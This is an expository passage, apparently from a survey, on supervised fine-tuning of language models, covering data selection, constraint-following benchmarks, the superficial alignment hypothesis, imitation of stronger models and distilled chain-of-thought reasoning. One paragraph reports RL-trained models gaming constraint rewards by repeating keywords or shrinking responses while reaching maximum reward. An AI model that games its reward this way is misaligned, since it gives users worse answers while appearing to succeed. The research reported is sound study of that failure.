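Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, tried to measure what extra examples contribute. They placed 2 million instructions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a 500 by 500 grid. A dataset's coverage was the number of grid cells containing more than one of its instructions. Depth was meant to capture how much a model can learn from each example. They estimated it by taking the drop in loss on the response between a base model and a version tuned on a small sample, dividing by the response's length, and multiplying by the number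 of skills the instruction requires. They then ranked each example against its neighbours on the map, because typical losses differ between subjects.

They built 36 training sets of 20,000 examples with different coverage and depth, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them, and fitted this equation:

log L = β₀ + β₁ log(depth) + β₂ log(coverage)

L is the loss on instructions held out from the same pool. Both β₁ and β₂ were negative, so greater depth and coverage were associated with lower loss. Together, depth and coverage explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in loss.

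Wu and colleagues' finding about depth and Harada and colleagues' finding that text with low perplexity is best could both be true, though they may seem to conflict. Perplexity depends on how high the loss is before training, while depth depends on how far it falls. The studies also made different comparisons, since Harada and colleagues compared whole datasets and Wu and colleagues ranked examples within small regions.

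A bigger concern is that the equation only predicts loss on more instructions of the same kind. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, SFT models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one epoch, but people preferred the models trained for longer, up to 16 epochs. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested their measures on benchmarks. They selected the deepest examples in each part of the map from a pool of about 650,000 mathematics examples. A model trained on 100,000 of these scored 64.9 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 58.6 per cent for one trained on 100,000 random examples. When both selections had 50,000 examples, the random one did slightly better.

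Training on a selected subset of a dataset may make a model worse at following instructions exactly than training on all of it. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares several ways of choosing such a subset. These methods improved scores on knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better results on IFEval. This fits the idea that training data needs some examples of each kind of constraint, even if its general quality is high.

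### Several constraints, and unfamiliar ones

IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, and developers often generate training data from the same list. To test whether models could follow others, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new types. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. They tested versions of Tülu 3 8B saved after successive stages of training, then trained one of them further with RL on constraints. The table shows the percentage of constraints followed.

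| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| SFT, DPO, then general RL with verifiable rewards | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| SFT, DPO, then RL on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

The drop from the first column to the second reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, because the researchers deliberately chose hard constraints for IFBench. In a better-controlled experiment, they changed only the numbers in the constraints. They trained models by RL on limits of, for example, 20 to 40 sentences and tested them on limits of 1 to 20. These models did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, or better.

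Some skills do carry over. In *VerIF* (2025), RL on just five types of constraint, including length and keywords, also improved performance on most of the other types in IFEval. The exceptions were constraints on the response's language and on how it starts and ends. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters was trained by RL on single requests, typically with 19 criteria each, and its score for retaining instructions over a conversation rose from 23.6 to 45.7 per cent. These results show what the models can learn through RL, but SFT on the same prompts might achieve less.

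RL on constraints can also make responses worse without lowering the constraint score. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required certain keywords, and the model simply repeated the keywords over and over. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on the same type of data. Its median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 while its reward reached the maximum. Training on their alternative, which also rewards the content the user asked for, did not cause this collapse.

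In the LIFT-Bench benchmark, models write a document on a given topic, with up to 80 constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one section, but none of the 17 models scored above 0.85 when the constraints applied to the whole document, even though there were far fewer of them. Another language model judged whether some of the constraints were met, and it agreed only moderately well with people, so small differences between models mean little.

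The benchmark also shows a weakness of small models that simple instructions can hide. Goldstein and colleagues fixed the number of constraints on one section and gradually added constraints elsewhere in the document. Each time they added more, GPT-5.5's score on the unchanged section fell by about 1.5 per cent, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano's fell by 5.5 per cent.

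## What the tuning adds and what pretraining already supplied

Instruction-tuned models follow many requests that their demonstrations never covered, so much of the necessary ability must come from elsewhere. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of demonstrations should be enough to tune a model.

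"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, on 1,000 examples with varied prompts and a consistent style of response, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

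Training 7-billion-parameter models on up to 16 times as many examples from one question-and-answer site did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of their answers, but training them on more varied prompts and better responses did. LIMA's training data originally contained no multi-turn conversations. Adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so the base model must have been close to doing it already.

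*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* supports the hypothesis by comparing base and tuned models token by token. The models make nearly the same choice at most positions, and most of the differences are in stylistic tokens. Hewitt and colleagues point out that models can agree this often and still differ in complex ways. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, yet it could be very hard to work out which moves to change and how.

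### How little it takes

Hewitt and colleagues therefore tried several kinds of tuning that each leave out something instruction tuning seems to need. Their main model was Llama-2-7B, and they compared each tuned version with the same model tuned normally on the LIMA data. Another language model judged which response was better, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the two were equally good.

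| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 |
| SFT on LIMA's responses without the instructions | 43.3 |
| SFT on 1,000 mathematics word problems | 23.7 |
| SFT on 571 poems | 22.9 |
| SFT on 374 short Python programs | 16.9 |
| SFT on 1,000 recipes | 14.6 |
| SFT on 1,000 chess games | 2.1 |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4 |

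For the second row, the researchers replaced every instruction with an empty string, so the training data didn't show which request each response answered. The model still did nearly as well as the normally tuned one. Some responses might have revealed the request by restating it, but the result hardly changed when the researchers removed most restatements and repeated the test on another base model, OLMo-7B. A model therefore does not need demonstrations to learn how responses relate to requests.

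The base model already seems able to match responses to instructions. The researchers took random pairs of instructions and checked whether a model, given one instruction, assigned a higher probability to its own response than to the other's. A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time. The base model passed 80.4 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned one 77.4 per cent. A base model can rank the two responses correctly and still answer badly, because it may give an even higher probability to something that is not a response at all, such as another request. If tuning makes responses in general more probable, the right one can become the most probable output.

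Tuning can work without showing the model what good responses look like. A poem is a bad answer to most questions, but when the model tuned on poems was asked how the US states got their names, it explained in prose. The model tuned on word problems also answered ordinary questions, though it often ended with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in its training data do.

Not all fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions. A model fine-tuned on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games open with one of a few moves, which makes the first tokens very predictable.

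Finally, they left the model's parameters alone and multiplied its probabilities by those of a small program:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule makes the end token more probable as the response grows longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model often began refusals with them. The third penalises tokens already used in the response. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4 and 16.3 per cent. So a change simple enough to write by hand can make a model follow instructions, though this does not show that SFT makes the same change.

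These win rates were also measured against a weak opponent, a small model trained on about 1,000 examples, and most of the variants still lost to it three times out of four. Instructions in the pretraining data probably do not explain the results, because OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, had a similar win rate of 43.7 per cent after tuning on responses alone.

### Measuring the missing information

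Small datasets, small changes to the parameters and short prompts all seem to show that tuning adds little, but they are hard to compare. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured all of them in bits. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score:

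C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), has the same definition, except that the program may use a model's weights θ, which do not count towards the program's length. A program that solves word problems unaided would have to contain a lot of English and arithmetic. With a language model available, it might need only a short prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks with a high C(T, δ) have a low C(T, δ | θ) when θ are the weights of a pretrained model.

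No algorithm can compute the shortest length in general, so the researchers wrote many programs and measured their lengths, counting the code and data but not standard software libraries. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained examples for fine-tuning the model, and others contained LoRA matrices. The researchers also used the model to compress the text, so that a token with probability p took up about log₂(1/p) bits. Text to which the model already assigns high probability adds very little to the length.

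Very short programs raised scores substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6 per cent without adaptation. A program of about 545 bytes brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent, and one of about 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4 per cent. In translation from English to French, about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the models needed longer programs and reached their best scores at slightly more than 1.25 megabytes, which is still tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining data.

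However, a short program can specify something other than style. "Count in base eight" takes only a few bytes but would change most answers to a set of sums. The measurements show how much information the model lacked, but not whether that information concerned format or method. Some of the first jump on GSM8K probably came from getting the base model to attempt the problem at all. Chan and colleagues raised this difficulty about base-model scores.

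Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never scored above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K with any program they tried. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6 per cent, but this required a program of about 625 kilobytes. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score after pretraining. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to either model's score.

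The researchers conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach. This follows partly from how they measure program length, which doesn't count the information that post-training stores in the weights. Both models' post-training data included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. A short program may be able to get the same score from the pretrained model, but none of those tested did.

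### Where more demonstrations keep helping

LIMA's flat ratings came from general requests. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of a single kind of task, such as mathematics, programming or questions that require several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

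P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. This pattern must eventually end because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, but more data kept helping within the tested range.

They then asked GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes by type. Training on 100 examples produced nearly all the improvement in format, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training sets grew to their full size of a few thousand examples. These results fit the hypothesis for style but not for reasoning.

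Their most telling comparison used two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 from GSM8K. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA version scored 14.7 per cent and the GSM8K version 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24 per cent. GPT-4o evidently favoured a conversational style over a correct answer. LIMA's ratings and Hewitt and colleagues' win rates also come from preference judgements, so they are better evidence about a response's style than about its correctness.

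Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that such results do not refute the hypothesis if it is stated for a particular score. A little information can take a model to 70 per cent, while reaching 90 may take much more. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis a matter of degree, and they do not say how short a program must be, or how high the score, for the adaptation to count as superficial.

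Another way to draw the distinction is by which part of the model has to change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) call knowledge superficial if a model can acquire it by changing only its final layer, the matrix that converts the network's internal state into logits. They trained a change to this matrix in Llama 2 base models to match the chat versions' token probabilities, and kept everything else fixed.

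The altered base models did as well as the chat models on tests of harmful and toxic content, but in mathematics they recovered only part of the chat models' gain. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 3.7 per cent, the altered version 14.0 per cent and the chat version 23.0 per cent. In one example, the altered model set out the costs of three kinds of pastry correctly, as the chat model did, but got the arithmetic wrong, adding 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

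This is good evidence that the chat models' training changed more than their choice of words, but not all of the difference is due to SFT, because that training also included human feedback. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a base model may contain knowledge that the final layer cannot extract. They showed that changing only this layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since other programs of the same length or shorter score higher.

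SFT can also help just by teaching the model a format, if RL follows. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K solutions, then applied RL with verifiable rewards. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was correct. When the training solutions were correct, the model scored 43.6 per cent after SFT and 60.7 per cent after RL. When every solution contained an error, the average was 13.8 per cent after SFT, but RL raised it to about 60.

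They also replaced the solutions with eight three-line examples of wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After RL, this model reached 69.3 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent for RL without SFT. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9 per cent, so the exact ranking may be partly due to chance, and the experiment covers only one small model on one set of problems. But the results after SFT alone show that, if no RL follows, it matters a great deal whether the reasoning in the demonstrations is right.

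### Copying a stronger model

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's responses and reporting that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. It therefore mattered in practice whether the models had gained ChatGPT's abilities or only its manner. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitation models, with up to 13 billion parameters and 150 million tokens of data. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

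The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. Before tuning, LLaMA produced a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on the most data, this rose to 81 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a second response from ChatGPT. But the general imitation data did not improve scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and some scores fell. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20 to 15 per cent, while ChatGPT scored 31. A larger base model helped much more than additional imitation data.

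Imitating ChatGPT on a narrower task worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and tuning on these raised the same model's score to 27 per cent. They still agreed with LIMA's main idea that pretraining is the chief source of ability. They also warned that training a weaker model to imitate one with more knowledge could teach it to guess, a risk whenever the tuning data contains facts unfamiliar to the model.

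Both the data and the base models have changed since the 2023 study. Jais 3's SFT data come to about 40 billion tokens, more than 250 times as many as the largest set in that study. Olmo 3's teacher models also generate long chains of thought, so the student model can imitate the reasoning as well as the final answer. Base models have improved, and some may need only a small set of these reasoning traces. The 2023 study is therefore a poor guide to distilled reasoning models. Its warning still applies to tuning a weak base model on general conversations, particularly if people judge the result by how it reads.

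### Where the network changes

If tuning affected only style, we might expect the important changes to be near the output, where the model chooses its words. The last layers do change the most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong et al., 2026) compared OLMo 2 and Mistral models before and after SFT. In the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, the representations before and after tuning were almost the same until about layer 56, then diverged sharply towards the output.

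But the layers that change most are not the most useful to train. When Zhao and colleagues used LoRA on just one intermediate fifth of the 7-billion-parameter model's layers, it scored 37.5 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 28 per cent with a similar number of trainable parameters spread over all layers. Training only the last fifth gave poor results, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding about the final layer. Across 1,070 models, Harada and colleagues also found that the size of the weight change about 60 per cent of the way through the network was most closely related to accuracy gains.

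The changes also differ between the parts of a layer. Attention modules carry information between positions in the text, while MLP modules transform the information at each position. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that instruction tuning changed the MLP weights substantially more than the attention weights in three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. But large changes are not necessarily important, so this measurement alone cannot show where instruction following comes from.

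*Represented but misread* describes a more direct test, which used true and false statements containing a negation, for example that a city is not in a certain country. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could tell true from false perfectly in both the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B. The base models' own answers were much worse. On a scale where 0 is chance, 4.54 is perfect and a negative score means the model tends to mistake true for false and false for true, OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus −0.88. After SFT, they scored 3.36 and 4.54. The base models already represented whether the statements were true, and SFT taught them to use that information in their answers.

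The experiment then copied internal activity from the SFT models into the base models, one layer at a time. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 activity at the words of the statement transferred 82 per cent of the improvement. SFT had therefore changed how this model represents a negated statement, as well as how it answers. In Apertus, the same kind of copying transferred at most 23 per cent, and most of the improvement came from activity at the words after the statement.

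SFT can also teach a model to use what it knows in the wrong way. In one experiment, OLMo 2 was trained on 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human-written and AI-written news articles. Its score for telling them apart rose to 4.28 on new articles, compared with −0.30 after similar training without these examples. On short chat messages, the same training pushed the score below chance, to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news do not mark AI-written chat in the same way. A probe could still separate the human-written and AI-written chat messages about as well as before.

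## Learning to reason from written-out solutions

One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. A demonstration could give only the answer, 6, or it could also show the working: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6. SFT uses the same loss for both, but the model learns much more from the worked solution.

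### Why the steps help

If the demonstration contains only the answer, the model must predict the 6 directly after the question, so it has to do all three calculations inside the network. The network's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence before each token. If the demonstration shows the working, each prediction needs only one calculation, as in the cafeteria problem, and the text serves as working memory.

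The steps also make the training signal more precise. If a demonstration contains only the answer and the model gets the 6 wrong, the gradient doesn't indicate which calculation failed. The model could also reach 6 by a wrong method, such as adding the four batches to the two dozen. Training on the answer alone reinforces this method as much as the right one, while training on the intermediate 8 and 96 discourages it.

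*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps, written by people and with solutions in ordinary language. The researchers, at OpenAI, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on about 7,500 of the problems. The version with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems after training on full solutions, but only 5.2 per cent after training on the answers alone. Part of this gap may be due to a calculator that filled in the results when the model wrote a sum in a special notation, which couldn't help a model that wrote only the answer.

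Scores rose slowly with model size. If the trend had continued, a model would have needed about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80 per cent of the problems, some 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. Better data soon made this estimate obsolete. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 12.3 million problems with solutions that GPT-3.5 had written as Python programs. Together with a verifier, a second model that chooses among candidate solutions, it scored 81.5 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent for GPT-3.5. Some of the improvement came from the verifier. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, using one to choose among 100 solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

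### Solutions the model writes itself

Because written solutions are expensive and questions with known answers are plentiful, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write its own solutions in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples in its prompt and had it write a chain of thought for each training question. They kept the chains that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. They removed the hint before training.

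The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| SFT on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

The answer-only models trained on every question. STaR with hints trained on 86.7 per cent of the CommonsenseQA questions and only 28.7 per cent of the GSM8K questions, because it had no acceptable chain for the rest. It still did better than the answer-only models on both datasets, although its only outside information was a few worked examples and the right answers.

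STaR is SFT, but it is also close to RL. Let J be the expected number of correct answers when the model writes a chain of thought r and then an answer ŷ to each question x. The gradient of J is

∇J = Σₓ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) ]

Here y is the known answer, and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Wrong attempts contribute nothing, as if they had been filtered out, and each correct attempt contributes the same update as SFT on that attempt. STaR only approximates this gradient because it uses the model's most probable response instead of a random sample and takes many training steps on the same data.

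The method works only if the model can already solve some problems. It failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition. The filter checks only the answer, so when a model guesses correctly, its bad reasoning enters the training data. On a five-option question, a guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied responses to get more correct answers, but this made the models worse because more of the correct answers came from wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written steps eventually became meaningless.

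Rejection sampling can also supply several solutions to the same problem. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a version that keeps correct solutions that use different equations or a different order of calculation. One solution might do in a single line what another does in two. Training on these varied solutions gives the model some evidence of which features of a solution matter and which are only one writer's choice.

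### Imitating long chains of thought

DeepSeek-R1 provided much longer solutions to imitate. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, had no SFT, but RL raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). R1 did have SFT, and an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the dataset for its second SFT stage at about 800,000 samples, some of which did not involve reasoning.

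DeepSeek also used its SFT data to distil R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models. These did better than small models trained with the same RL. A likely reason is that a small model rarely finds a long correct solution by itself, which leaves RL little to reinforce. The distilled models with 32 and 70 billion parameters also outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, then found that far fewer traces could produce a large gain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 per cent, or from 5 correct answers to 17. The model also improved from 84.8 to 90.8 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 48.9 to 57.0 per cent on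 the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning, unlike in Harada and colleagues' experiments with smaller models. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so it didn't need these traces to learn how to answer a question.

Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, went further by using about a thousand examples or fewer. Both chose hard and varied problems. Yu and colleagues cite them as evidence that a small, carefully selected dataset can greatly improve reasoning, a result that resembles LIMA's for conversation. The improvement depends on the base model, because a thousand solutions can cover only a small part of mathematics.

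More data can still help. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions to about 500,000 problems. Trained on solutions from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, Qwen2.5-32B scored 82.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 77.7 per cent on the 2025 one. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 64.5 per cent on the 2024 test, more than the larger model trained on 17,000 traces, although the two models also learned from different teachers. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.9 per cent. The strongest models of late 2026 score much higher, but developers also train them with RL, so their results don't show what SFT can do alone.

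### What the student copies

A long trace contains calculations, a sequence of ideas, and phrases such as "wait" that often come before a correction. To find out which of these matter, Li, Cao and colleagues altered 4,618 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered set. The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

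| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70 per cent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |

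The researchers conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. The results for shuffled and deleted steps support the claim that structure matters. Shuffling the steps removed the whole gain. Deleting the reasoning left a clear, correct explanation of each answer, yet training on these explanations made the model worse than it had been before training. When the researchers deleted two thirds of the steps, the model copied the appearance of long reasoning, using words like "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and writing nine times as much, but its average score was only 53.5 per cent.

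The evidence that content hardly matters is weaker. A random replacement digit is correct a tenth of the time, so when 70 per cent of the digits are replaced, the right digit still appears in about 37 per cent of positions and each wrong one in only 7 per cent. The right digit remains the best prediction, so the model can learn to ignore the errors. When all digits are random, every digit is equally likely, and the score collapses. The traces with wrong answers probably also contain many correct steps. Small differences between the other rows mean little, since a single AIME problem changes the average by 0.8 points.

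Errors that follow a pattern seem to do more harm. Misra and colleagues based the errors in their training data on a model's own failures, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each mistake through the rest of the solution. Training on these errors caused the steep drop in their model's score before RL. Their model was also much smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, so it may have had less existing ability to rely on.

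An even smaller dataset can separate the effect of a solution's form from that of its content more clearly. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on ten worked solutions for each benchmark. Its average score over five benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 64.0 per cent. Ten solutions with wrong answers raised the score almost as much, to 62.6 per cent, and solutions with disordered steps or garbled characters raised it to about 52 per cent. After training on ten answers without working, the model scored 8.3 per cent, presumably because it had learned to skip the working it would otherwise have written.

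Training on solutions with shuffled steps helped here but not in the earlier experiment, probably because the starting models differed. The base model used here gained just from learning to set out a solution, which the instruction-tuned model in the earlier experiment could already do.

Training on ten examples helped models that were weaker at mathematics much less. Llama 3.1 8B's average score across six benchmarks rose from 3.6 to 11.2 per cent, far below the 38.9 per cent of its official instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek-Math-7B's rose only from 9.9 to 10.2 per cent. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to as many as 2,500 per dataset did not raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average further. Raghavendra and colleagues saw steady gains over a similar range with Llama and Mistral models, which may have had more to learn from such solutions.

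### Choosing a teacher

If a student copies the structure of its teacher's reasoning, two teachers that get the same problems right may still produce different students. Li, Xi and colleagues tested this with two teachers that perform about equally well, gpt-oss-120b and a newer version of R1. Both teachers attempted the same set of problems, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. The table shows the students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

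| Student | Trained on R1's solutions (%) | Trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Yet the students fitted R1's solutions better, with training loss falling to between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss-120b's. Neither more training nor allowing longer responses closed the gap in scores. This result is an exception to Harada and colleagues' finding that text with low perplexity makes better training data. R1's solutions contained more tokens that were very easy to predict, which lowered the average loss without teaching the students much.

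The researchers had another model label what each step of the reasoning did. R1 often moved on to a new idea before following the last one far, while gpt-oss-120b tended to pursue a line of deduction to its end. The students picked up these patterns, and those trained on R1's solutions often got stuck in side branches. To check this explanation, the researchers deleted random steps from both sets of solutions and retrained the students. Scores fell sharply for students trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions but hardly at all for those trained on R1's, so many of R1's steps were unnecessary. Removing the R1 solutions that branched most often raised the average score by 3.6 points, even though it left less training data.

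Imitating exploration therefore helps only up to a point. The deletion experiment with QwQ's traces showed that students can need to see the search for a solution, but R1's traces show that a search with too many abandoned ideas can hold them back. The student's ability matters too. When Yang and colleagues used only ten examples, R1 was a worse teacher than the much weaker Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They suggest that small models cannot learn R1's long, wordy style from so few examples but can easily imitate concise solutions from a related model.

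### New ability or easier access?

A higher score after SFT could mean that the model can solve new kinds of problem, or that it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. To separate the two, researchers sample many responses to each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the average of this over all problems. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time. After tuning, it solves six of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 54 per cent, but pass@100 falls from 99 to 60 per cent. The tuned model solves six problems much more reliably, but it solves none that the base model could not.

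In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this kind of reversal after RL with verifiable rewards. The RL models were better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. This suggests that RL mostly raised the probability of solutions the base models could already produce. Yu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that SFT, by contrast, can increase the number of problems a model can solve.

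SFT can also make a model overconfident, so that it produces less varied solutions. Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model for up to 100 epochs on the same solutions. Its success rate with a single guess kept improving, but its chance of getting at least one of 100 guesses right peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped as its solutions became less varied. They therefore trained for only two epochs when they needed varied solutions to train a verifier.

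Distillation from a stronger model seems to have a different effect. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 responses to each problem from existing models, grouped those with similar text, and counted the groups. The table shows the average number of distinct correct and incorrect solutions per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and three models trained from it.

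| Training | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| SFT on R1's traces | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| SFT on R1's traces, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

RL removed many incorrect solutions and some correct ones. SFT added correct solutions but left most of the incorrect ones, which helps explain why developers often use RL after SFT. The researchers conclude that SFT teaches strategies the base model lacked, and they found the same pattern in larger models and in programming.

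The counts do not quite prove this. A model that is right more often has more correct responses to group, so the number of groups can rise with accuracy alone. The models also came from different developers, who used different training data. Pass@k is a weaker measure of reasoning at large k, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time.

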